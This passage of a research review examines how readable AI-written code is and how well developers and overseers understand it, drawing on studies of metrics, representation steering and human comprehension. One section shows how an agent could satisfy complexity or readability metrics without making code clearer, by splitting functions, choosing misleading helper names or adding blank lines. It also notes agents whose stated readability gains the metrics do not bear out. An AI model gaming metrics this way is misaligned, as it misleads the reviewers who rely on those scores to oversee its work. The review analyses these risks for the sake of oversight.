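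Other tests don't involve people. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) compared language models' readability judgments with those of a reference classifier. The models agreed well with the classifier on original and refactored code, but less well after two other kinds of change. When the researchers repeated the tests, the models' answers varied in 9% to 15% of them. High agreement would show only that a language model can reproduce the classifier's judgments.

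### Predicting what readers have understood

A readability rating is still an opinion. De Silva and colleagues also asked language models which of two methods an average software engineer would understand better, then compared the choices with readers' claims of understanding and their test answers. GPT-5.4 improved on the baseline by 42% when judged by how many readers claimed to understand, by 27% when judged by the number of correct answers, and by only 6% when judged by the share of readers with three correct answers.

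De Silva and colleagues suspect that language models respond to the same cues that make people feel they have understood. They tested this on pairs in which more people claimed to understand the first method, but more of them were wrong about it. The language models failed to choose the second method in about two-thirds of these pairs. With the order reversed, they failed to choose that same method in about three-quarters, so the order seems to have influenced them too.

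This evidence is weaker than it looks, because readers who give up can't be overconfident. A method that every reader gave up on would count as perfectly understandable on this measure. A language model that chose the other method would be marked wrong, even though that choice was sensible.

### Measuring whether a model understands a program

Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, took a different approach. Instead of asking models to predict human understanding, they measured how well the models themselves understood Scalabrino and colleagues' methods, and checked whether people had understood the same ones. They tested nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in four ways:

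- **Questions.** The model answers three multiple-choice questions about a method, 50 times each, and the most common answer counts. It passes if it gets at least half of the questions right.
- **Consistency.** The model summarises the method's purpose 50 times. If the summaries are similar enough in meaning, the model passes.
- **Comparison with a reference.** The model passes if its summaries resemble one written by a stronger model (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro).
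- **Judgment.** One of the stronger models reads the summaries and decides whether they are correct. The model passes if at least half are.

For the second measure, the researchers calculate the average similarity over all pairs of summaries:

consistency = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × the sum of M(a, b) over all pairs

where k is the number of summaries and M(a, b) is a score for how similar two of them are in meaning. They use half of the summaries to set a threshold that 90% of the methods pass, and the other half for the test. So a model will pass on about 90% of the methods almost regardless of how much it understands.

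The measure also can't distinguish understanding from confident error, because a model that makes the same mistake 50 times is perfectly consistent. StarCoder2-15B is the clearest example. Among the cases that people had understood, it passed the question test in only 10.5% but the consistency test in 90.7%. It passed in 16.3% when its summaries were compared with a reference, and in none when the stronger models were the judges. Rong and colleagues rightly conclude that consistency needs an outside check, although the stronger models can also be wrong.

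### Why agreement looked closest for professionals

Rong and colleagues report that the models agreed best with professional developers, and suggest that this is because models learn largely from code that professionals wrote. That sounds plausible, but most of the pattern has a simpler explanation. With the reference comparison, GPT-4o passed on every method. If a model always passes and people understood a share p of the cases, then:

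F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Its F1 therefore depends only on how many people understood the code. Working backwards from the published scores gives those shares:

| Readers | GPT-4o's F1 | Share of cases that readers understood |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 0.592 | 42% |
| Master's students | 0.654 | 49% |
| PhD students | 0.769 | 62% |
| Professionals | 0.864 | 76% |

Six other models have the same four scores. A model that passes on everything matches the professionals more often because they answered more questions correctly.

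Doing this doesn't raise a model's AUC, which was close to 0.5 on most tests for all readers together. For professionals, AUC was somewhat higher at certain thresholds, with a best result of 0.743 for Qwen2.5-14B on the consistency measure. With the reference comparison, the nine models' peaks ranged from 0.586 to 0.706. The curves for students mostly stayed near 0.5, which is some evidence that the models agree more closely with professionals. But these peaks were picked from nine models and many thresholds, and Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment had only 13 professionals, so some of them are probably due to chance.

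Rong and colleagues also told the models to act as a bachelor's student, a master's student, a PhD student or a senior engineer. This mostly left the agreement unchanged and sometimes reduced it. When GPT-3.5 played a senior engineer, its F1 on the question test fell from 0.867 to 0.719 for professionals. The researchers think the models change their style, for example by using simpler words as a bachelor's student, but don't reproduce how such a student reads.

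Similarly, De Silva and colleagues found that removing the facts about each reader from their prompts hardly changed the language models' predictions. To imitate a novice usefully, a model would have to make the mistakes a novice would make on that particular code, and those are hard to predict from a job title or years of experience.

### Whether a model's understanding is evidence about people

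If a language model can explain a program correctly, the program at least contains enough information for some reader to work it out. But in Rong and colleagues' data, a pass by GPT-4o on the question test hardly helped predict whether people understood the code. Readers had understood it in 57.0% of all cases, and in 57.6% of the cases where GPT-4o passed. GPT-4o failed in only about 5% of cases, too few to show whether its failures help predict when people won't understand the code.

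Newer models will probably be even less informative in this way, because they fail on fewer methods. When De Silva and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the questions that readers had answered, its F1 for predicting readers' average scores was 0.134. It would have scored 0.107 by answering at least two of the three questions correctly for every method, so it must have done so for nearly all 50, whereas human readers averaged less than half marks on 37 of them.

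A weaker model might predict human comprehension better, since more code would be difficult for it. Rong and colleagues found mixed results. CodeLlama-13B passed the question test in 14 cases, and readers had understood the code in 11 of them. StarCoder2-15B passed in 16 cases, but readers had understood the code in only nine, about the same proportion as across all cases.

The larger problem is that different things are difficult for models and for people. A language model was presumably trained on the documentation for `getCookie` and many programs that call it, so it may immediately identify that the method can return null. If a model's training covered nearly all such information, its results can't show which parts a particular reviewer doesn't know.

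## Scoring the readability of code written by AI

Several research teams have run readability models and complexity metrics on code written by AI. Some compared AI and human solutions to the same task, and others followed whole projects after developers started using AI tools. None of these studies tested whether people understood the code.

### Comparing solutions to the same task

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, from May 2026, compares Python functions written by people with those written by five language models on 2,735 tasks. A thousand tasks come from World of Code, an archive of open-source projects' histories. The researchers took functions of 5 to 100 lines from a 2021 release of the archive, before AI coding tools were common, and turned each function's documentation into an instruction for the models. The other 1,735 tasks are puzzles from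 the website LeetCode, where the human version is the most upvoted solution from before 2022.

The models solved about 95% of the LeetCode puzzles, and the researchers left out the failures. They had no tests for the World of Code functions, so some of the AI versions they scored may not work.

To score the code, the researchers pooled 61 features from the models of Buse and Weimer, Posnett, Dorn, and Scalabrino. They trained a classifier on Dorn's 360 rated samples, adding one feature at a time and keeping those that improved its predictions. The classifier correctly classified 74.4% of the held-out samples with 21 features and 77.5% with 25, so it was wrong about a quarter of the time even on code written by people. The researchers didn't check the scores against anyone's ratings of AI-written code.

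The table shows how often each model's version scored higher than the human one:

| Model | World of Code | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 64.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 60.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| All five | 57.5% | 51.2% |

Over all 13,263 pairs, the AI versions scored slightly higher. The effect was small (r = 0.104), and with that many pairs, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The kind of task affected the score far more than whether a human or an AI wrote the code. On the classifier's scale, human code averaged −0.15 for World of Code and 3.15 for LeetCode, while AI code averaged 0.22 and 3.25.

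An inaccurate scoring model would also tend to produce a near-tie, because random errors push the share of wins towards 50%. The result is decent evidence that AI-written functions resemble human ones in features such as line length, layout and vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that people find them equally readable.

### Different problems behind similar scores

The researchers then looked at why some versions had scored badly. For each task they picked the highest-scoring of the five AI versions, and they sampled 500 pairs from each source. The AI version scored higher in 733 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because it was the best of five. Two of the researchers read both versions and labelled the problems in the lower-scoring one. These are the shares of all the labels in each group:

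| Problem | Human-written code (221 labels) | AI-written code (144 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate comments | 27% | 7% |
| Inconsistent style | 26% | 10% |
| Excessive complexity | 19% | 33% |
| Poor structure | 11% | 11% |
| Poor naming | 10% | 15% |
| Unexplained values | 3% | 6% |
| Duplicated code | 3% | 1% |
| Redundant comments | 1% | 17% |

There are far fewer labels than pairs, so the table shows the mix of problems but not how common they are. People tended to explain too little and format their code inconsistently. The models more often wrote needlessly complicated logic and comments that repeated the code. Some AI code also had unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries, several variables that did the same job, and blank lines that didn't separate anything.

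These differences matter to an overseer even if the average scores are equal. A reader can skip a redundant comment in a second, but may need much longer to work through an unnecessary branch, and may have to look up an unfamiliar library call in the documentation.

However, the labels are not an independent check on the scores, because the researchers looked for problems only in the version that the classifier had scored lower and had to decide which group of the classifier's features explained the low score. They may have missed problems that the classifier can't detect.

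Asking for readable code seems to help a little. In one experiment, Claude 4.6 received 16 prompts for each of 328 short problems. Adding a description of the desired style, or a list of things to avoid, to a bare task description raised readability scores significantly. When a prompt already contained everything else, only the function signature (its name and inputs) made a significant difference. The seven optional parts of the prompt together explained less than 30% of the variation in scores. A developer can also ask for a clearer version afterwards, but usually has to read the first version to know what to ask for.

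### Complexity after a project adopts AI tools

Short functions written on request may not resemble the code that results when AI tools change a project over several months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopters. For example, if complexity grew by 15% among the adopters and 5% among the others, the estimated effect would be about 10%.

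Adopting Cursor raised a project's total Cognitive Complexity by an estimated 41.6%, according to one paper's results table, though its discussion section gives 25%. The total covers the whole codebase, so it can rise because the functions are harder to understand or because there are more of them.

In a second model, Cursor's estimated effect was about 9% after adjusting for the codebase's size and its complexity the month before. The first model, which gave the 41.6% estimate, also adjusted for lines of code, so the difference can't simply be attributed to size. Because the second model adjusts for the previous month's complexity, it may leave out increases that had already built up. He and colleagues conclude that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex. They also question whether metrics designed for human-written code suit AI-written code.

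*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to coding agents, which can write and submit whole changes on their own. Total Cognitive Complexity rose 34.9% in projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, and 42.9% in projects that had already used AI editors.

The projects that had used AI editors did not add significantly more lines after adopting agents, so the volume of new code probably doesn't fully explain their rise in complexity. But their complexity was already above the expected level two months before adoption, so something else may have started the rise. Their share of comment lines also rose by 22%. These comments might help readers, or they might be redundant.

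*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the projects where an agent came first, comparing those that kept written instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, alongside the code with those that didn't. Complexity rose by 26.7% in projects with instructions and 52.7% in projects without them.

The evidence that a few pages of instructions could halve the problem is weak. If the two estimates are independent, the gap between them is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The projects with instructions were also more popular and more active, and some of their developers may have written the instructions only after adopting agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses.

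### Changes that agents describe as improvements

Coding agents sometimes state that a change is meant to make code easier to read. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched the messages attached to 1.38 million commits (saved changes) by these agents and found words such as "readability" or "clarity" in only 0.3% of them. They then calculated metrics for the code before and after 403 of the matching commits that changed Python code.

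Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% of the commits and fell in 9.7%. The number of lines rose in 71.5%, and the Maintainability Index, on which a higher score is supposed to be better, fell in 56.1%. Horikawa and colleagues take this as a sign that agents don't have a robust understanding of how to make code readable.

That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers measured the index with Radon, which scores it from 0 to 100, and the median change was only −0.12. The index also tends to fall as code gets longer, and some commits may have included unrelated changes. The researchers didn't apply the same metrics to people's readability commits, which might look just as bad, since Fakhoury and colleagues found that readability models failed to capture developers' own improvements. The figures do show that the metrics often don't match an agent's stated aim.

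### Steering a model towards readable code

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, tried to make models write more readable code by changing their internal representations. These are long lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. The method targets comments, naming and cyclomatic complexity, and works like this:

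1. The researchers prepare pairs of programs that differ in one respect, such as the same function with and without comments.
2. They run both programs through the model and subtract one internal representation from the other.
3. For each of the three respects, they subtract the average difference and find the direction in which the remaining differences vary most. They require the three directions to be perpendicular, so that pushing along one interferes less with the others.
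4. While the model is running, they add the directions to its representation at chosen layers.

The last step is a simple sum:

h′ = h + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃

Here h is the original representation, h′ is the new one, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three directions. The numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how far to move the representation along each direction. A beginner could increase the number of comments, for example, without retraining the model. Subtracting the average difference in step 3 is a little odd, because that shift from unreadable to readable code is the most obvious candidate for the direction the researchers want.

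The researchers tested the method on three models with 13 to 15 billion parameters, using 300 short Python problems. The paper doesn't report any tests with human readers. In one test, they asked the models questions about prepared pieces of code, such as whether the comment density was high. Steering made the models more likely to give the answer that the researchers counted as positive, but it might simply have made them more inclined to say yes. A model can also recognise good names without using them in the code it writes.

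Another test compared how likely the models were to produce readable and unreadable versions of the same code. Steering made the readable versions more likely relative to the unreadable ones. This test is closer to writing code, but the researchers had decided in advance which versions were readable.

To measure the loss of correctness, they asked the models to pick the correct program out of four. Accuracy fell by 0.28% to 0.95% at the strengths they highlight. These drops are reassuringly small, but the test measured how well the models chose between programs, not whether the programs the models wrote passed any tests.

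The paper's examples also show how narrow the targets are. Its example of good commenting is a function with one line of logic and a comment that lists the steps in that line. The researchers in the May 2026 study might well have labelled that comment redundant. Its example of low complexity does everything in a single expression, while the higher-complexity version uses a loop, which some readers would find easier.

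### When the score becomes the target

Other researchers want AI tools to use metrics as they work. Agarwal and colleagues suggest including maintainability metrics in agents' planning and prompts. Horikawa and colleagues suggest using a checking agent to reject changes that increase the number of lines or Halstead's measures. Either proposal would turn a metric into a target, which a model might be able to hit without making the code clearer.

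Suppose a team tells an agent to keep the Cognitive Complexity of every function at 5 or less. `count_high` scores 6, so the agent moves the test on each row into a helper:

```python
def is_high(row, limit):
    if row is None:
        return False
    return row.score > limit and row.ok

def count_high(rows, limit):
    count = 0
    for row in rows:
        if is_high(row, limit):
            count += 1
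    return count
```

The program returns the same answers as before, but the scores change:

| Measure | Original | With the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Cognitive Complexity of any function | 6 | 3 |
| Total Cognitive Complexity | 6 | 5 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity, counting each condition | 5 | 3 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity, counting each condition | 5 | 6 |
| Lines, leaving out blank ones | 8 | 10 |

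The highest score halves because the test for `None` and the `and` now count towards the helper instead of `count_high`. Total Cognitive Complexity falls by only one point, because the test for `None` is no longer inside a loop and so loses its extra point for nesting. But total cyclomatic complexity and the number of lines go up, so the change would stay within a limit set for each function but fail the length check that Horikawa and colleagues propose. If their 403 commits included many changes like this one, and the researchers added up complexity across each file, some of the increases they found could be reasonable attempts to make code clearer.

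Splitting functions lets a reader follow the loop without thinking about every condition, then check the conditions separately. A tester can try `is_high` on a single row without building a list. An accurate name also lets the reader treat the conditions as a single chunk.

*Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) tested a similar idea on six mathematical functions. It compared a single long expression with versions that stored parts of it in variables with meaningful or meaningless names. The variables made little difference in simple cases. In complicated ones, meaningful names probably helped, but breaking up the expression did not seem to help much by itself. Six functions is a very small sample, and the results may not apply to helper functions, which can be in another file, while variables stay next to the code that uses them.

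The evidence for helper functions themselves is weaker. Tempero and colleagues compared well-named helpers with one long, commented method and didn't find that splitting the code helped. The redundant variables in the May 2026 study also suggest that AI tools can add too many intermediate steps. Splitting probably helps most when the extracted code is complicated and the helper has an accurate name.

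`count_high` was already short, so the benefit here is likely to be small. The drawback is that someone who reads only the new `count_high` can't tell that it skips missing rows, even from the name `is_high`. If the missing rows are crashed experiments, the skipping may be what an overseer most needs to notice.

Suppose the agent had called the helper `at_least` instead. The name uses ordinary words and looks reasonable next to `limit`, but it is wrong because the code counts only scores above the limit. If the limit is 5 and the only row has a score of 5 with `ok` true, the program returns 0. A reader who trusts the name and doesn't open the helper would probably answer 1.

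Renaming the helper doesn't change the number of lines, the Halstead measures or either kind of complexity. It also wouldn't lower the score from a model that checks whether names contain English words. Wang and Barr's surprisal features might change, but the change could be slight because `at_least` is nearly right.

Some scores are even easier to raise. For example, just adding blank lines to `count_high` improves its score on Posnett's formula. An agent rewarded for that score would have reason to add blank lines wherever it could, and meaningless blank lines were already one of the problems with the AI-written code in the May 2026 study.

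A team could reduce this risk by using complexity scores only to decide which code people should review first, and by keeping the scores out of the agent's prompts and training rewards. Some risk would remain, because a model may have learned common complexity limits from the code and style guides in its training data.

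## Testing how well people understand code written with AI

Metrics can show how AI-written code differs from human code, but researchers have to test people to find out who understands it. Several teams have done so since 2025. Their experiments differ most in what the participants did while the code was being written. Some wrote it themselves, some asked a chat model for help and combined its answers, and some instructed an agent that edited the files. Few of the experiments tested people who were given finished code, as an overseer usually is.

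Before AI tools were common, researchers had little reason to ask whether programmers understood their own code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked through the 95 experiments in Wyrich and colleagues' review and found none that tested people on code they had written themselves.

### Getting help from a chat model

Oertel and her co-authors ran their own experiment with 35 participants, a mix of students, university staff and professional developers. Each participant got three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a string, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task alone, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the remaining one. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

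Both solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. The researchers then put mutations into the code, such as a reversed condition or a number off by one, and asked the participants to find them without running the program. The participants hadn't known this was coming, so they had no special reason to study their code. For the task they hadn't solved, they searched a solution that the researchers had taken from an existing library or generated with a language model.

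| | Own code | Code made with the chat model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations in the code | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Share found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average number found | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Correct lines wrongly marked, as a share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People did best on their own code, but the difference from the chat-made code was fairly small. After adjusting for the task, the order and people's programming skills, Oertel and colleagues estimate that participants took 32.5 seconds per mutation found in their own code, 22% less than the 41.6 seconds they took in the chat-made code. With only 35 people, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%.

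Some of the difference comes from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the mutations in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chat-made code. Someone who remembers typing `>` will notice a `<` without working out what the line does. The researchers accept that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension, though people who rated their understanding of a solution more highly also found its mutations faster.

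How people used the chat model also seems to have affected how quickly they found mutations. The researchers measured what share of the lines in each final solution had appeared in the model's answers, and how much of the task description the participant had copied into the prompts. People who scored high on either measure took longer to find each mutation, and those who scored high on both took even longer. One participant used the phrase "tests pass, zap, done" to describe how they checked the generated code.

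This doesn't prove that copying caused the poor understanding. The participants chose how to use the model, and those who found the task hard may have both copied more and been worse at finding errors. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it fits several terms to only 35 solutions. But it makes sense that people who paste a description into the model and copy its answer learn little about the code.

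The experiment probably favoured the chat model, because each solution was a single method and participants searched it within the same session. Three participants said that for tasks this small they understood generated code about or nearly as well as their own, but they expected the gap to grow with larger tasks. The chat model was also fairly weak. It was a self-hosted version of Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off, and it failed all ten of the researchers' trials when given only the description of the grade task. Participants who had to correct its code presumably got to know that code better than they would have if the first answer had worked. However, the researchers suggest that a stronger model might write code closer to what developers expect, which could make it easier to understand.

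In an experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), students who used ChatGPT remembered less of their work than students who used ordinary web search. The 55 undergraduates each did three short tasks in C. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the search group 69%. But on a quiz about the tasks immediately afterwards, without the code in front of them, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. When asked for any one line from their own submission, 48% of the ChatGPT group and 85% of the search group recalled one accurately.

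The search group also spent longer on the tasks, about 24 minutes on average compared with 16, and this alone might explain why they remembered more. The result would still be relevant in practice, since saving time is one of the main reasons to use ChatGPT. But the quiz tested recall, so the result may not apply to code review, where the reviewer normally has the code on the screen.

### Directing an agent

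A coding agent leaves even less for the user to do, because it edits the files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a chatbot that made users write the code. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a tic-tac-toe game with a 5-by-5 board and two symbols placed per turn. Half used an agent and could accept or reject its changes. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of a few lines. Both tools ran on the language model GPT-4.1.

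The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own code, three of each type. A language model wrote the questions by filling in templates, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Pick which of two equivalent snippets is yours | 59% | 96% |
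| Say what a piece of your code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict what would happen if the code changed | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap was in recognising one's own code. Guessing between the two snippets gives the right answer half the time, so if everyone who didn't recognise their snippet guessed, only about 19% of the agent users' answers came from recognition, compared with 92% of the chatbot users'. This has little to do with understanding, because both snippets did the same thing, and someone who had never seen either could still explain both well.

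The questions about purpose are better evidence. The students could see the code, for example the function that draws the board, and had to choose the best description of its purpose. Agent users scored 23 percentage points lower, a large gap for code they had requested and could have reviewed less than an hour earlier.

Agent users did no worse than the other group on questions about the effect of a change, such as what would happen if the loop that draws the board left out the last row. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the page behaved but not how the code worked. The first explanation doesn't fit the scores very well, since both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The second is plausible, because people who build something with an agent spend much of their time trying it out. But with 27 students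 in each group and three questions per student, the true difference could be as much as 17 or 18 points in either direction.

It would be useful to know which explanation is right. An overseer who needs to predict what a program will do might manage with knowledge of its behaviour, as long as they come across the unusual cases when they run it. Someone who has to find a hidden fault or explain why the program works also needs to understand the code.

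### Code that the agent made longer

The researchers also calculated metrics for each student's JavaScript file, which contained most of the game's logic:

| Metric | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 125 | 83 |
| Halstead's volume | 3,930 | 2,787 |
| Entropy of the tokens | 5.40 | 5.21 |
| Share of lines with comments | 13% | 7% |

The agent users' files were about 50% longer and had nearly twice the share of comments. (The paper states in one sentence that they had fewer comments, but its table shows more.) The files were longer partly because they met more of the game's requirements. Volume per line was about the same in both groups, at 31 and 34, so the agent wrote more code rather than denser code.

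Agent users whose files were shorter and had fewer comments answered more questions correctly. Balepur and colleagues take this as a reason to train agents to write more readable code. It might be, but the result comes from only 27 students, and those who understood the task well may have given more precise instructions and so received shorter code.

Students who paid more attention to the agent's changes tended to understand more. The seven who at least sometimes accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions. The six who at least sometimes sent a new prompt without reviewing the last change, and so accepted it automatically, averaged 62%. The more careful students had done better on a test of web programming before the experiment, so skill may account for some of the difference. Even the more careful students averaged less than the chatbot group, which averaged about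 84%.

Finally, all the students extended their game without the agent, for example by adding a reset button. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers estimated that the agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with a more complete game and lost about 20 because they understood it less. These estimates rest on correlations, since the researchers couldn't control how well students understood their code, but they show how two groups can perform equally well even when one understands its code less.

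### How often people look at the code

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens and brain activity (EEG) of 11 students in two 20-minute sessions. The students used GitHub Copilot Chat in one session, where they mostly made the changes themselves, and the Cursor agent in the other. One session was on their own project and the other was on an unfamiliar web application.

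The researchers divided each session into cycles, which run from one prompt to the next, and noted what the students looked at in each cycle:

| | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, own project | 73% of cycles | 29% |
| Read code, unfamiliar application | 62% | 34% |
| Looked at the running application, both projects | 47% | 83% |

People using the agent most often went straight from the prompt to the running application without reading the code or the agent's account of what it had done. This fits Balepur and colleagues' finding that agent users could predict behaviour but were worse at saying what pieces of code were for. But the two studies tested different people on different tasks, and Schutz and colleagues didn't measure comprehension.

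The EEG results were less clear. Mental load, measured by the ratio of theta to alpha waves, was about 30% higher with the agent than with chat. The researchers conclude that delegating to an agent doesn't make the work easier. But they had usable EEG from only three students who used the agent on their own projects, and they compared them with six others who used chat. They sensibly report the EEG results without statistical tests. Even if the difference is real, the extra load might come from writing longer prompts and checking the application rather than from thinking about the code. The study also had no session without AI, so it can't show whether either tool lowers the load compared with ordinary programming.

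An experienced developer can also get good results while barely looking at the code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao and colleagues observed ten professional developers who used Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar application of about 67,000 lines. One passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for explaining the work, and told the researchers, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 out of 14 for explaining the work.

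The other eight were either above the middle of the group on both tests and understanding, or below it on both. The four who did well on both spent only 1.5% of their time viewing code and about a quarter watching the agent work. So developers may be able to learn how a change works by following the agent closely. But 6 of the 14 points were for describing how the work had gone, which a developer could do without understanding the code in detail.

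### Learning a library or finding one's way around a codebase

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested developers' knowledge of a library rather than their understanding of one program that used it. They randomly assigned 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them knew, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz.

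The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score of the group without AI, though news reports described it as "17% lower". The AI group wasn't significantly faster. Developers without AI ran into more errors caused by misusing the Trio library, and The Decoder reports that this apparently helped them understand its main ideas.

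InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This gap is larger than the one between developers who had the assistant and those who didn't. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more eager to learn.

The trial doesn't show whether people understood the particular programs they had made, but it still matters for oversight because reviewers often need to know a library to understand code that uses it, as with the cookie snippet. If developers use AI to work with unfamiliar libraries and learn less about them as a result, they will be less prepared to review the next program that uses them.

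Some studies have found smaller differences or none. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, gave 15 graduate students two features to add to a sports website with 3,818 lines of code. With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, but their scores on questions about the codebase didn't change significantly.

This result is hard to interpret because everyone worked without Copilot first. By the time the students switched it on, they had spent half an hour in the same codebase and answered questions about it, so their scores should have gone up. If they didn't, Copilot may have held them back, or the students may have been tired. A sample of 15 could also easily miss a moderate effect. The researchers put Copilot second so that it wouldn't influence how people worked without it, but having half of the students start with Copilot would have made the comparison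 much more informative.

After writing some code, the students who understood the codebase better went back to look at code 4.7 times as often as the others. This fits what Balepur and colleagues found about reviewing changes, although good programmers may simply check their work more.

Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 people showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. But the participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it. They struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to new tasks. AI can therefore make a large difference to some people without changing the average. With 21 participants, it is hard to tell how common such people are.

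### Receiving the code finished

All of these people had at least asked for the code or worked on it, but an overseer may have done neither. The closest case is the unseen code in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, most of which came from a language model. After the same adjustments as before, people took 87.2 seconds to find each mutation in it, about twice as long as in code they had made with the chat model and 2.7 times as long as in their own code.

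In this experiment, whether people had taken part at all mattered more than whether they had written the code themselves. This seems reasonable, because people who prompt a model have to think about what the code should do, read at least some of the answers and deal with whatever goes wrong. Five participants said that the mistakes they made while solving a task later showed them where to look for errors.

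But the detection rates exaggerate the disadvantage of unseen code. The unseen code contained five mutations instead of four, because the researchers didn't want people to rely on a fixed number. A participant who had already searched two programs might still have expected four and stopped after finding them, which would limit the score to 80%. In absolute terms, people found slightly more mutations in the unseen code than in the chat-made code. The longer times and larger share of false alarms are stronger evidence that unseen code was harder.

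Using mutations to compare people who took part with people who didn't also has a problem. The participants' solutions had passed the tests before the researchers changed them, so anyone who remembered a solution had a mostly correct version to compare with. In real work, the error is usually there from the start. If a developer and an agent both overlook the crashed runs in `count_high`, the developer will remember the faulty version and see nothing unusual about it. A fresh reader might be more likely to notice the error. Nobody in these experiments searched for errors that the AI had made and the tests had missed, so it is unclear how much taking part helps people find them.

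Overseers differ from the participants in other ways too. The participants knew that every program contained errors, had a description of what each method should do, and had only one method to search. A reviewer who expects most code to be correct will probably search less carefully, and may have to work out what the code should do from the code itself. But a reviewer can run the program, write tests and ask the developer questions, which the participants couldn't do while they searched.

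A research team that wants to know whether an overseer understands a program therefore has to test the overseer, or someone who comes to the code in the same way. Testing the person who prompted the agent isn't enough. That person could score well because they remember making the program, while the colleague who has to approve it starts without that knowledge. The person who prompted the agent may also understand little, like the developer who passed 112 tests and couldn't explain anything.

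### Cognitive debt

Many people now describe the gap between the code a team has and the code it understands as "cognitive debt". The term comes from technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 when he compared releasing immature code to borrowing money. The team moves faster at first but has more work later because the code is harder to change. With cognitive debt, a team saves time by letting an AI system write the code, but somebody has to spend time understanding it later.

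Oertel and colleagues point out that researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for several different things. Kosmyna and colleagues introduced it to describe reduced mental engagement in an EEG study of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), it means that a team loses its shared understanding of a system. Oertel and colleagues apply it to individuals, who have cognitive debt if they don't understand a system well enough for a specific task. This definition is the easiest to test because it specifies a reader and a task.

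The experiments support the claim that people can produce working code with AI but understand it less well than if they had written more of it themselves. Oertel and colleagues found this for chat, and Balepur and colleagues found it for agents. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, all the solutions had passed the tests, so tests alone wouldn't have revealed the difference in understanding.

The evidence that people later lose the time they save by programming with AI is much weaker. Oertel and colleagues' participants took 14 minutes 31 seconds to program with the chat model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it, so they saved about 10 minutes. They then spent 30 seconds longer searching the chat-made code for errors. At that rate, they would have to search it about 20 times to lose the time they had saved. But they also missed more of the errors, and a single missed error could take up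 far more than 10 minutes later.

The debt metaphor implies that gaps in understanding grow if nobody fixes them. When Bergh and Vassar repeated their quiz after 48 hours, the ChatGPT group was 13 points behind instead of 12, which isn't a significant change. So these students didn't forget faster than the others. But this only tests how well people remember one piece of work over two days. The more worrying possibility is that a team accepts hundreds of changes, each of which makes the next one harder to understand, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

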